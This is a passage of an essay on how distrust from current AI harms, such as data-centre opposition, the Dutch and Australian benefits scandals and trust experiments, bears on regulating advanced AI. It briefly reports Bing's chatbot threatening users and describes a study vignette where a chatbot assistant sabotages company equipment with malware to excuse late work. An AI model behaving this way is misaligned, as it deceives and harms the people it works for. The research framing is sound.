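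*AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes how Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023, seemed to make some sceptical experts and commentators take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still doubted that language models were really intelligent, but became more worried about how fast companies were deploying them. The essay acknowledges that these are a few anecdotes, but they suggest that concern carries over more easily when the current harm resembles the later one. For example, a chatbot that threatens people looks like an early version of a system nobody can control, whereas a biased hiring tool looks like ordinary discrimination.

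Distrust can also work against carry-over. People who already see warnings about superintelligence as an industry ploy take every scandal as more evidence that the companies are dishonest, and so as another reason to disbelieve the warnings.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, makes a different objection in Transformer's article. He fears that a popular movement that takes on everyone's grievances will drop existential risk when laws are being written, and that a badly run movement could damage AI safety experts' credibility. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whoever is organised will shape the result. Both could be right, since a movement may be necessary to pass a law but have little reason to make that law address existential risk.

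Laws prompted by anger over current AI harms can help regulate advanced AI later, even if voters haven't thought about advanced AI at all. Stix and Maas point out that regulation written for one purpose is often the second-best tool for a new problem, and better than waiting for a slow process to produce a new policy. If a legislature responds to a child's death by requiring AI companies to report serious incidents and open their systems to independent testers, officials may later be able to use those powers on a much more capable model. A ban on companion chatbots for minors may protect children well, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to test a model for its ability to help make a biological weapon.

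How much public anger helps therefore depends largely on how broadly someone has drafted the law before there is a chance to pass it. Even a broad law mainly helps with rules on developers, because other safety measures need the public to cooperate or to let others make judgments on its behalf, and anger can't easily bring that about.

### Does attention last long enough?

Public attention usually fades. Birkland draws on Anthony Downs's account, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm and later realises what it would cost to solve. Opponents of regulation can exploit this by delaying the process until the alarm has passed. Covid-19 was a far larger shock than any AI incident so far, but much of the political will to prepare for another pandemic faded once normal life returned.

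The usual reply is that a law can outlast the attention that produced it. If a good proposal is ready, legislators need to be alarmed for only a few months, because the agency they create will still exist after voters have lost interest. This is a good answer about passing a law, but it doesn't settle the erosion view's point about the years of enforcement that follow.

Repeated AI harms may make people more alarmed, at least at first, and Kingdon's research gives some reason to expect this. By the tenth story about a harmful chatbot, though, readers may have stopped being shocked, and they may treat a warning about a much more dangerous system as more of the same. Birkland recounts that when Kingdon interviewed transport experts over several years, they brought up aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago a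 few months later. Two disasters close together look like a trend rather than a fluke. Letters containing anthrax had a similar effect when they arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks, even though nobody knew whether the two were connected.

Birkland also gives a reason to doubt that this will continue indefinitely. In fields where disasters are common, a new one adds little information because everybody already has an explanation and a preferred policy. He suggests that American school shootings may show how clearer positions can make opponents of change resist it harder. If AI incidents follow that pattern, the first few will help safety measures pass the most, and later ones will mostly confirm what each side already believes.

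## The case that distrust produces the wrong measures

A distrustful public can get much of what it asks for and be no safer from advanced AI. People act against what they can see and already resent, such as data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their models. A town council can refuse a data centre a permit. But the danger of an advanced system depends mostly on things the public cannot see, such as how a laboratory trained the model, what the model can do, and who could steal a copy.

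Supporters of the misdirection view agree with the demand view that harms lead to action, and with the erosion view that later safety measures may be harder to put in place. Legislators who have just passed a popular measure against AI may think they have dealt with the subject, and campaigners may have used their best chance on it. Without some such effect, a moratorium on data centres that does nothing about advanced AI would fail to help, but it wouldn't make safety measures harder to put in place.

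### Blunt measures and popular movements

The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) argues that AI has become a focus for older worries about jobs, energy bills and online safety, at a time when few people trust their government to handle them. In the institute's polling, 45 percent of British adults saw AI as a risk to society and 16 percent saw it as an opportunity. Governments respond with visible measures, such as moratoriums on data centres, which ease political pressure without addressing the underlying problems. The institute would prefer them to build up "assurance", meaning the testers, auditors and accreditation bodies that can check whether an AI system is trustworthy. It warns that public anxiety and hasty decisions after nuclear accidents contributed to decades of stagnation in nuclear energy.

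The institute worries mainly about slower innovation and lost competitiveness. Someone who fears advanced AI could see the same slowdown as a benefit. The paper therefore gives good reasons to think moratoriums are blunt, but little reason to think they increase the danger from advanced AI.

The institute's largest known backer, Larry Ellison, also has a stake in the matter as the founder of Oracle, a software company that operates data centres. The New Statesman reports that his personal foundation has donated or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021. Lighthouse Reports (2025) traced the money through the institute's accounts and American non-profit filings, and helped interview 29 current and former staff. According to Agência Pública, the institute has replied that Ellison is one of many major funders, that there is no conflict of interest and that it ringfences donations.

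In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably fail by the standards of the safety advocates who wanted to build it. Technical arguments about losing control of AI attract few people, so organisers would have to draw on other grievances.

Such a movement needs demands that stay the same for years, because its members see a change of goal as a betrayal. But researchers know too little about which policies would make advanced AI safe, and their proposals change as the technology does. Leicht's examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) and a limit on models trained with more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations. A movement built on either demand would by now be campaigning for something unworkable.

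Members of a popular movement also could not see whether they were succeeding, because nobody can observe the probability of an AI catastrophe falling. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, which lets them move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing their purpose. Some apparent victories on AI might be counterproductive, for example if companies stopped selling their most capable models and used them only internally. Leicht fears that, with unstable demands and no visible progress, a popular movement would drop existential risk. Politicians could then satisfy the call for "AI regulation" with laws that have little to do with that risk.

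He also thinks an engineered movement would damage the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike out a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed the opposition was spontaneous. If groups with safety funding had organised it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed angry calls as manufactured.

John Sherman, who runs a channel about AI risk for general audiences, objected that no mass movement has succeeded without the masses. Leicht replied that he opposes only organisations strategically incubating a movement, not the public taking part. Another reader pointed to Brexit, whose supporters regrouped around new goals after winning, but added that expanding goals seldom make for good policy. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, interviewed for Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, gave a more encouraging precedent. The protest group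 Insulate Britain was unpopular for blocking roads, but her organisation credits it with raising the profile of home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

Leicht instead proposes a set of narrow organisations, each with its own constituency. He admires Encode, a youth group that made progress by supporting legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. That is a current AI harm, so he objects less to using public anger than to gathering all of it into one movement. He gives reasons for his prediction but doesn't study past movements, so earlier cases of public distrust of a technology are a useful check on it.

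### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread among British cattle in the 1980s through feed made from animal remains. Ministers told the public for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a new and fatal brain disease from infected cattle. That disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. Lord Phillips's official inquiry found in 2000 that the government had not lied, but had been so anxious to prevent alarm that people felt betrayed when it announced the probable link.

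Genetically modified soya from the United States arrived in European ports that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. European governments stopped approving new modified crops after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling the crops and tracing them through the food supply. The halt lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission allowed the sale of a modified sweetcorn.

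Nobody had shown that an approved crop made people ill, and the evidence of safety has since become stronger. In 2010, after 25 years of research by more than 500 groups, the Commission concluded that modified crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016, the US National Academies found that they posed no greater danger to health. The environmental evidence was more mixed. In British farm trials published in 2003, fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects than conventional fields, because of the weedkillers farmers could use on them. Fields of modified maize did better than conventional maize on these measures.

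The timing of opposition to genetically modified food fits the usual account, in which officials' failures over BSE in beef turned people against an unrelated technology. Other evidence fits less well. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled purée of genetically modified tomatoes in February 1996, and it sold well for about two years after the BSE announcement. In Austria, more than 1.2 million people signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997, over four years before the country found its first case of BSE. A research project on public perceptions of agricultural biotechnology, which ran focus groups in five European countries, reported in 2001 that participants cited the BSE crisis as an example of how regulators normally behave when a risk is uncertain, not as the start of their distrust.

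That opinion of regulators was at least partly justified, and some of the resulting rules addressed the problems behind it. The European Union founded a food safety authority in 2002 to separate scientific advice from the politicians who act on it. The EU also strengthened environmental assessment and required labels on food in which more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient came from modified crops. But cultivation didn't recover under the better rules. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is unsafe, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow one type of modified maize commercially, mostly in Spain.

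Distrust thus produced both an institution that Europe needed and a lasting barrier to crops that had done no known harm to health. The barrier supports the misdirection view, but the precedent as a whole does not support the stronger claim that distrustful publics get only the wrong measures.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany's misdirected measure, closing its nuclear plants, may have killed people. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, the government ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid within days. They never restarted, nor did an eighth that was already idle. Parliament voted that June to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a brief extension during the energy crisis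 that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Germany's Reactor Safety Commission had reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. The accident had changed the politics far more than the engineering. But German opposition to nuclear power predated the accident. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, so Merkel was returning to an older policy that she had recently abandoned.

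*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data on the power system to estimate which power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated the cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version put those deaths at about 1,100 a year. Kharecha and Sato (2019) estimated that Germany and Japan together could have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels instead of nuclear power.

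Defenders of the nuclear exit point out that German coal burning fell over the decade and that renewables grew by more than the reactors had produced. The economists answer that coal would have fallen faster with the reactors still running. That is right if Germany would have built the same renewables anyway. Some supporters of the exit doubt this because they think closing the reactors was part of the political bargain that funded the wind and solar farms. The death estimates also depend on how much harm a slight increase in pollution does when it reaches millions of people, and the overall judgment depends on how much weight one gives to a rare accident and to nuclear waste. Even with these uncertainties, it is hard to believe that closing working reactors while coal plants still had spare capacity caused no deaths in the early years.

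The German figures depend on what replaced nuclear power. Germany still needed the electricity after the reactors closed, and a dirtier source supplied part of it. Similarly, the effect of a town or state refusing a data centre depends on where the computing goes instead.

### Limits on data centres

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first American state to halt new permits for large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's one-year halt applies to centres that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). She cited utility bills and natural resources as her reasons, and the halt will end once the state has finished its environmental standards. Maine's governor had vetoed a similar bill in April.

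In Texas, a much larger market, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's grid operator on 3 August to stop connecting new data centres until it had audited them. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists what the audit covers: each project's financing, tax incentives, power, water, ownership and effects on its neighbours. The list does not include what the computers will do. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the order treats AI, cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage alike, and may not apply to a centre that generates all its own power.

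Abbott also halted environmental permits on 21 September, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the state was issuing them again by 16 November. By 28 November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. The effect of that pause is hard to judge from the size of the queue. Projects had requested more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record demand, but the chairman of the utility commission had said in June that much of it would never come to Texas.

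On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits or new requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the successful measures were milder than the bans or complete halts described in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Several apply only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts, or for a period such as 180 days. Voters' main concerns were electricity, the size of the buildings, tax incentives and having a say in the decision. An organiser in Florida told Capital B that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door.

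A higher electricity bill is a real harm, but it isn't damage done by an AI system. Much of this opposition might exist even if every chatbot worked perfectly. It is therefore weaker evidence that distrust from current AI harms produces the wrong measures than one might infer from the number of votes.

None of these state and local measures requires anyone to test a model, report an incident or protect a model from theft. They could reduce the risk from advanced AI only by leaving companies with less computing power, and the effect so far is probably small because existing data centres keep running and companies can build elsewhere. The operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's halt would push investment out of the state, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned in an interview with Higgins (*In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*)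 that it could go overseas. If the computing moved to a country with weaker oversight, the halt could slightly increase the risk.

These critics have a commercial or political interest in building, and their argument is weakened by the fact that companies that could easily move would have little reason to fight restrictions. Capital B cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Moving takes time, and each new restriction leaves fewer good sites. Restrictions across many states might eventually delay some training runs, even though one town's ban would not.

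A national bill comes closer to addressing advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop companies building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed laws in three areas. Roll Call's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts* (2026) reports that one of those laws would have the federal government review AI products before their release. The moratorium would pressure Congress to pass a more precise rule, much as five European governments blocked modified crops until they got labelling. The bill also draws openly on current AI harms. In a statement from her office (2026), Ocasio-Cortez blamed the lack of federal law for sexual deepfakes, AI surveillance and rising electricity bills. But WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*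 (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

### Violence

Some opposition has turned violent. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside the company's headquarters, reportedly with a manifesto listing other AI executives' addresses. Within two days they arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at Altman's house, and later released them pending investigation. Earlier that month in Indiana, the councilman Ron Gibson, who had recently approved a data center, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" on his doorstep, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026).

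The attack on Gibson fits the misdirection view, since a local official has almost no influence over how companies develop AI. The petrol bomb attack fits it less well, because the suspect's apparent motive was fear of advanced AI, not anger over a current harm. Transformer reports that he had written about the existential risks of AI and posted messages on a chat server run by PauseAI, which condemned the attack. The applause on social media may be better evidence of how the wider public feels, because much of it came from people outside the AI safety community who seemed to resent the executives as billionaires.

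Frightening an executive doesn't make a model safer, and it can make regulation harder. Opponents can associate peaceful critics with the attackers, as Leicht had feared, and local officials may become less willing to deal with the subject at all. Transformer's article argues, to the contrary, that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and that the climate movement grew very large without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

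### A blunt brake is still a brake

People who want AI development slowed can accept most of the criticism of data-centre limits and still support the limits. They think advanced AI is dangerous mainly because companies are building it faster than anyone can learn to control it, so anything that slows data-centre construction helps a little, whatever the voters' reasons. Sanders's office said the national moratorium would slow AI development so that democracy could catch up.

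They add that nobody was offering them a better measure. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) describes towns and counties in at least 14 states pausing data centres while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Residents had some power over land but none over models. Working quietly with officials had produced more precise rules, but these were easy to undo. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had included transparency requirements for developers. The public also could not wait for the companies to restrain themselves, because competition discourages any of them from slowing down first, as *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues.

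This is a good defence of the people who voted for the limits, since they used the power they had, but a weaker defence of the limits as a safety measure. Rodriguez's own idea of a slowdown would stop companies from building more powerful models while leaving everyone free to use the existing ones. A cap on electricity would limit computing power for both, and a company could respond by serving fewer customers while it kept training its next model. The AI researcher David Krueger also wants a more exact target. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), he claims that voters really want a pause on AI itself, and that the way to get one is to control the chips. The ballot measures can't confirm his claim about what voters want, because none of them was about a pause on AI.

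Researchers could settle part of this dispute with evidence. They could follow the projects that New York and Texas held up and record how many reappeared elsewhere, where, and how much later. They could also check whether legislators who vote for a moratorium become more or less likely to vote for testing requirements afterwards. If the projects reappear within months and the legislators lose interest in further regulation, the misdirection view will look right. If construction slows overall and legislators use moratoriums to bargain for stronger laws, the moratoriums will have worked better than their critics expected. Even then, it would matter whether anyone used the extra time to make advanced AI safer.

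Other disagreements would remain after any such study, because people want different things. The Tony Blair Institute wants countries to adopt AI quickly, so it would count a slowdown as a loss, while PauseAI would count it as a success. Leicht judges a policy by whether it reduces the danger, which a popular slowdown might or might not do. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent of voters chose to restrict data centres. A resident who wanted lower bills and cleaner air may have picked the right target for her purpose, even if the vote did nothing about advanced AI.

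## Whether distrust spreads from one AI failure to other systems and to government

Someone who loses her benefits because of a faulty algorithm has good reason to distrust that algorithm. The erosion view's second premise is that such distrust spreads to the institutions that will have to guard against advanced AI. Experimenters have mostly tested a smaller step, whether distrust spreads from one AI system to another.

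### From one system to another

For *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and publicly recorded their plans before collecting data. In one study, 205 Americans read a news story about Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

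People who had read about an algorithm expected more mistakes from the next algorithm than the others expected from the next person. Longoni and colleagues called this greater generalisation "algorithmic transference". It recurred with other public services and other participants:

| Failure in the story | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
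| Home care hours | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security payments | 300, nationally representative | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud checks | 202 with a background in computing or high tech | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

The last column, Cohen's d, is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. A d of 0.35 is a modest effect. If the answers follow a bell curve, it means that about 64 percent of the people who read about an algorithm gave a higher rating than the average person who read about a human, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

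Longoni and colleagues think the gap exists because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated how similar algorithms doing such work are to each other at 5.60 out of 7, and how similar people doing it are at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 70 percent of the gap. Participants who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI generalised as much as those who scored badly.

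The gap disappeared when participants learned that states hired different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common. It also disappeared when they read that a person would make the final decision in the second state. A government could tell the public either of these things after a scandal, but saying that a person makes the final decision would reassure people more than it should if that person approved whatever the algorithm recommended.

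None of the main studies had a control group that read about no failure, so they can't show how far one failure lowers people's opinion of other algorithms, only that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Some participants may already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes. Longoni and colleagues can reply that a general dislike of algorithms would not have disappeared when participants learned that the algorithms were different. That is a good reply, but a control group would have settled the question more directly.

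The first experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) compared the effect of a chatbot's misconduct with that of a human's. The 720 American participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on the company's equipment so that it could blame the damage for its late work. In the other, it installed ordinary software without incident. Participants then rated how likely assistants of the same kind, chatbot or human, were to behave immorally, for instance by breaking the law. Reading about the sabotage raised the rating from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

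The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked how likely "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" were to behave badly. The rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61 after participants read about sabotage by an AI, while the rating for humans rose only from 4.05 to 4.15 after they read about sabotage by a human. This difference is the "double standard" in the paper's title. However, participants still thought AIs less likely than humans to behave badly, even after reading about the sabotage.

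Participants made these moral judgments minutes after reading an invented story, and Manoli and colleagues did not check whether the judgments lasted. They also did not measure trust directly. Someone may think an AI system is capable of wrongdoing and still rely on it to summarise a document.

Later research supports the basic finding. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* that people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human errors in four experiments. They attributed this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found in *One Bad Apple* that participants who had worked with several algorithms became less willing to use unrelated ones after one performed badly.

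These researchers agree on the effect, but their explanations suggest different remedies. If people think all algorithms are alike, a developer has to show that its system differs from the one that failed. If they think AI can't learn, the company whose system failed might limit the damage by showing that it has fixed the fault.

Distrust of a person seems to spread less easily to the AI system that person uses. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a human expert who worked with AI support. They trusted the expert less after the expert failed, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. A study of that size could miss a small change, but the result suggests that it matters a good deal whether the public blames a scandal on the software or on the officials who used it.

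### From the algorithm to the agency

Some of Longoni and colleagues' studies come closer to the erosion view because they asked about public bodies. In one, 200 people read that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had mishandled most of the complaints it received. Those told that an algorithm was responsible were less willing to take a complaint to their own state's consumer protection agency than those told that a person was responsible (d = 0.52). In another, 200 people read that a county police department in Pennsylvania had failed in its monitoring of child abuse, then rated how much they would trust a police department in Rhode Island. Average trust was 2.52 out of 7 after an algorithm's failure and 4.02 after a person's, the largest difference in any of these studies.

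A failure at one public body lowered trust in another, as the erosion view predicts, but the distrust may have been limited to agencies that used the same technology. One group rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if the police also used an algorithm, while the other group rated a department that used a person. Someone could distrust a police force if it used an algorithm and still trust it completely if it used a person.

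A laboratory where human experts test AI models might therefore lose little trust after a welfare scandal, while one that relied on one AI model to test another would be likely to lose more. In a further study, participants who read about a brand's error expected less trouble from another brand (4.21) than participants who read about an algorithm's error expected from another algorithm (5.14). Similarly, a person who blames a chatbot company for a failure may mostly suspect that company, while a person who blames "the AI" may suspect every chatbot.

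### Why lost trust may be hard to regain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He gave 103 students a list of 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its management. Bad news changed their trust far more than good news did. Slovic suggested that failures are more visible than successes, because an accident has a date and a place while a year of safe operation is an absence of accidents. People also find sources of bad news more credible. And once they distrust an institution, they tend to avoid it, so they miss the experiences that might change their minds.

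Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. The Psychologist, a magazine, describes research in which people trusted psychology less after reading that many of its findings had failed to replicate. Trust was no higher among those who also read that 83 percent of recent papers now replicated, though the researchers cautioned that they might have missed a small benefit.

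The main objection is that people interpret news through what they already believe. British opinion of genetically modified food was poor by 2004, so respondents may have accepted bad news about it more readily because the news matched their views. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested this in two surveys, about nuclear power and the food supply, and found evidence that people's initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. If so, a scandal should do a great deal of damage to a regulator that people already distrust, but less to one they trust.

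Even if each failure affects trust more than each success, trust need not keep falling, because successes can be far more common. Airlines have survived many crashes because safe flights far outnumber them. The principle makes the erosion view's third premise, that distrust lasts, more plausible but doesn't establish it. One of Slovic's events is also encouraging for regulators, because students said their trust would rise substantially if a board of local citizens and environmentalists could legally shut the plant down.

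### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show why a score was high. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, could have to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. By 2025, the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

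The model was only partly responsible. It influenced whom officials investigated, but they reclaimed the whole benefit because they interpreted the law strictly, an interpretation the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. In one case, an anti-fraud team stopped payments to hundreds of parents because they all used the same childcare agency. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the judges. Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month, but his party won the most seats again in March and he remained prime minister until 2024.

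Trust in national politics fell. According to Statistics Netherlands, about four in ten adults trusted the House of Representatives in 2019, more than half in 2020 and fewer than a third in 2022. The 2020 figure was unusually high because people rallied behind the government early in the pandemic, so 2019 is a fairer starting point. The scandal also coincided with a Covid-19 curfew, very long coalition negotiations and rising energy prices, so national figures can't isolate its effect.

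Trust in judges and the police stayed at around three-quarters, which is hard to reconcile with distrust spreading indiscriminately across the state. Judges may even have kept more trust than they deserved, since they had upheld the harshest rule. Some of the distrust of parliament was warranted rather than spillover, since it had passed the strict law and then failed to notice its effect on families.

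The scandal also led to more oversight. In December 2022 the government opened a public register of the algorithms its agencies use. In January 2023 the Dutch data protection authority, which had fined the tax authority for discriminatory use of nationality data, set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. Its budget was 1 million euros in the first year and was due to reach 3.6 million by 2026. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* argues that distrust can prevent misbehaviour when it is channelled through proper oversight, and the Dutch reforms are a reasonable example. They help only a little with controlling advanced AI, because the register covers software that public bodies use and gives nobody access to models that companies are still training. The supervisory department may matter more, since its staff study the risks of AI in general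 and could apply what they learn to more capable systems.

The MP Pieter Omtzigt, who had helped expose the scandal, founded a party in 2023 that campaigned for better government and won 20 of the 150 seats that year. Many of its voters were presumably very distrustful of the state, but they supported a party that wanted to repair it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much simpler. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared the fortnightly income people had reported while claiming benefits with their annual income in tax records. When the figures didn't match, it could divide the annual income by 26 and assume the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

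Suppose a woman was unemployed from July to December and then earned A$26,000 from January to June. The calculation treated her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when she truthfully reported no income. The government would conclude that she had claimed too much and send her a debt notice. She then had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

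Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people through Robodebt. The government had recovered about A$750 million of that before it agreed to refunds. Robodebt used no machine learning, and its faulty step was a division that anyone could do by hand. The Dutch model did learn from data, but neither system resembled advanced AI. Both cases are relevant because they show how the public reacts when a government automates a decision badly.

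The Australian Election Study, a long-running academic survey, shows little sign that Robodebt reduced trust in government nationally. The share of voters who thought people in government could be trusted fell from 43 percent in 2007 to 26 percent in 2016, before newspapers began reporting on Robodebt at the end of that year. It was 25 percent in 2019 and 30 percent in 2022. The 2022 survey came before the royal commission's well-publicised hearings, so the figures can't rule out a later effect.

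A national average could also hide a large loss of trust among the victims. The people who received unlawful debts made up roughly 2 percent of Australian adults. Even if all of them had trusted the government beforehand and none did afterwards, the national figure would have fallen by only about two points, which an ordinary survey could easily miss. The Dutch parents were a much smaller share of their country. Scandals like these can change national opinion only if they affect people who just heard about them.

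A new government set up a royal commission in 2022. It heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and in July 2023 it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It mostly blamed ministers and senior officials, some of whom had known of legal advice that the method was unlawful. Its 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit them. The government accepted both at least in principle, but was still consulting on the framework in late 2024. Meanwhile, it replaced the tribunal that hears appeals against official decisions and restored a council that advises on administrative law.

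The two scandals support the demand view more clearly than the erosion view, since both led to proposals for stronger oversight and neither clearly caused a collapse of trust in the state. But they are a selective sample, because both became famous. Many smaller failures may upset people and erode trust without leading to an inquiry or a reform.

### Suspicion of people who warn about advanced AI

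Many people who warn about advanced AI work, or used to work, for the companies that build it. This adds to the suspicion that such warnings are an industry ploy. Critics voiced the same suspicion about the 2023 statement on extinction risk. On this view, the warnings make the companies' products sound powerful, and large companies may want rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that favoured it.

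The companies' behaviour only partly fits the idea that they want strict rules. Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license the most powerful models, but *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. Even if the companies don't want strict rules, the public could reasonably conclude that their warnings are a poor guide to what they will do.

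This suspicion may have little to do with current AI harms. Ng and Sacks objected to commercial motives, and they could have done so even if no chatbot had ever hurt anyone. Harms could still add to the suspicion by making people doubt what the company responsible says next. It is less clear whether people would also doubt an independent academic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, but people who don't follow the field may still see him as part of the industry.

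Researchers could test whether distrust spreads by having some people read about a company's harmful chatbot and others read about something unrelated. Both groups would then read the same warning about advanced AI, attributed to the company, a university scientist or a government laboratory. If the chatbot story lowered trust in all three sources, distrust would have spread to people who had nothing to do with the failure. If it lowered trust only in the company, governments could avoid much of the problem by having someone else deliver the warnings.

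People may be as suspicious of reassurance as they are of warnings. In an informal Twitter poll, most of the 972 voters said they would not believe AI experts who claimed to have proved reassuring results about safety. The voters were self-selected followers of one account, so the poll can't show what the public thinks. But such distrust would matter for a government laboratory, which would need people to believe it both when it called a model dangerous and when it called one safe.

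## Whether people who distrust AI and government still want rules

People who have stopped trusting their government may still want it to regulate AI companies because they trust the companies even less. If many people think this way, distrust could spread to government, as the erosion view expects, without reducing support for rules on developers. Economic research on regulation suggests that many people think this way, but research on carbon taxes suggests that distrust of government makes people reject the policies it proposes.

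### Why distrustful people might choose corrupt regulators

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, tried to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government. Their model has three stages:

1. Families raise their children to be either civic, which means treating strangers decently, or uncivic, which means being selfish outside the family.
2. Everyone votes on whether people should need an official's permission to start a business.
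3. People try to start businesses, and they also serve as officials. Civic owners harm nobody. Uncivic owners harm everyone else, for instance by polluting, and the harm from each exceeds what an average business produces.

Officials can't tell which applicants are civic, so a civic official follows the rule and refuses everyone. An uncivic official gives permission in exchange for a bribe. Only uncivic applicants pay, and only if their business is productive enough to cover the bribe.

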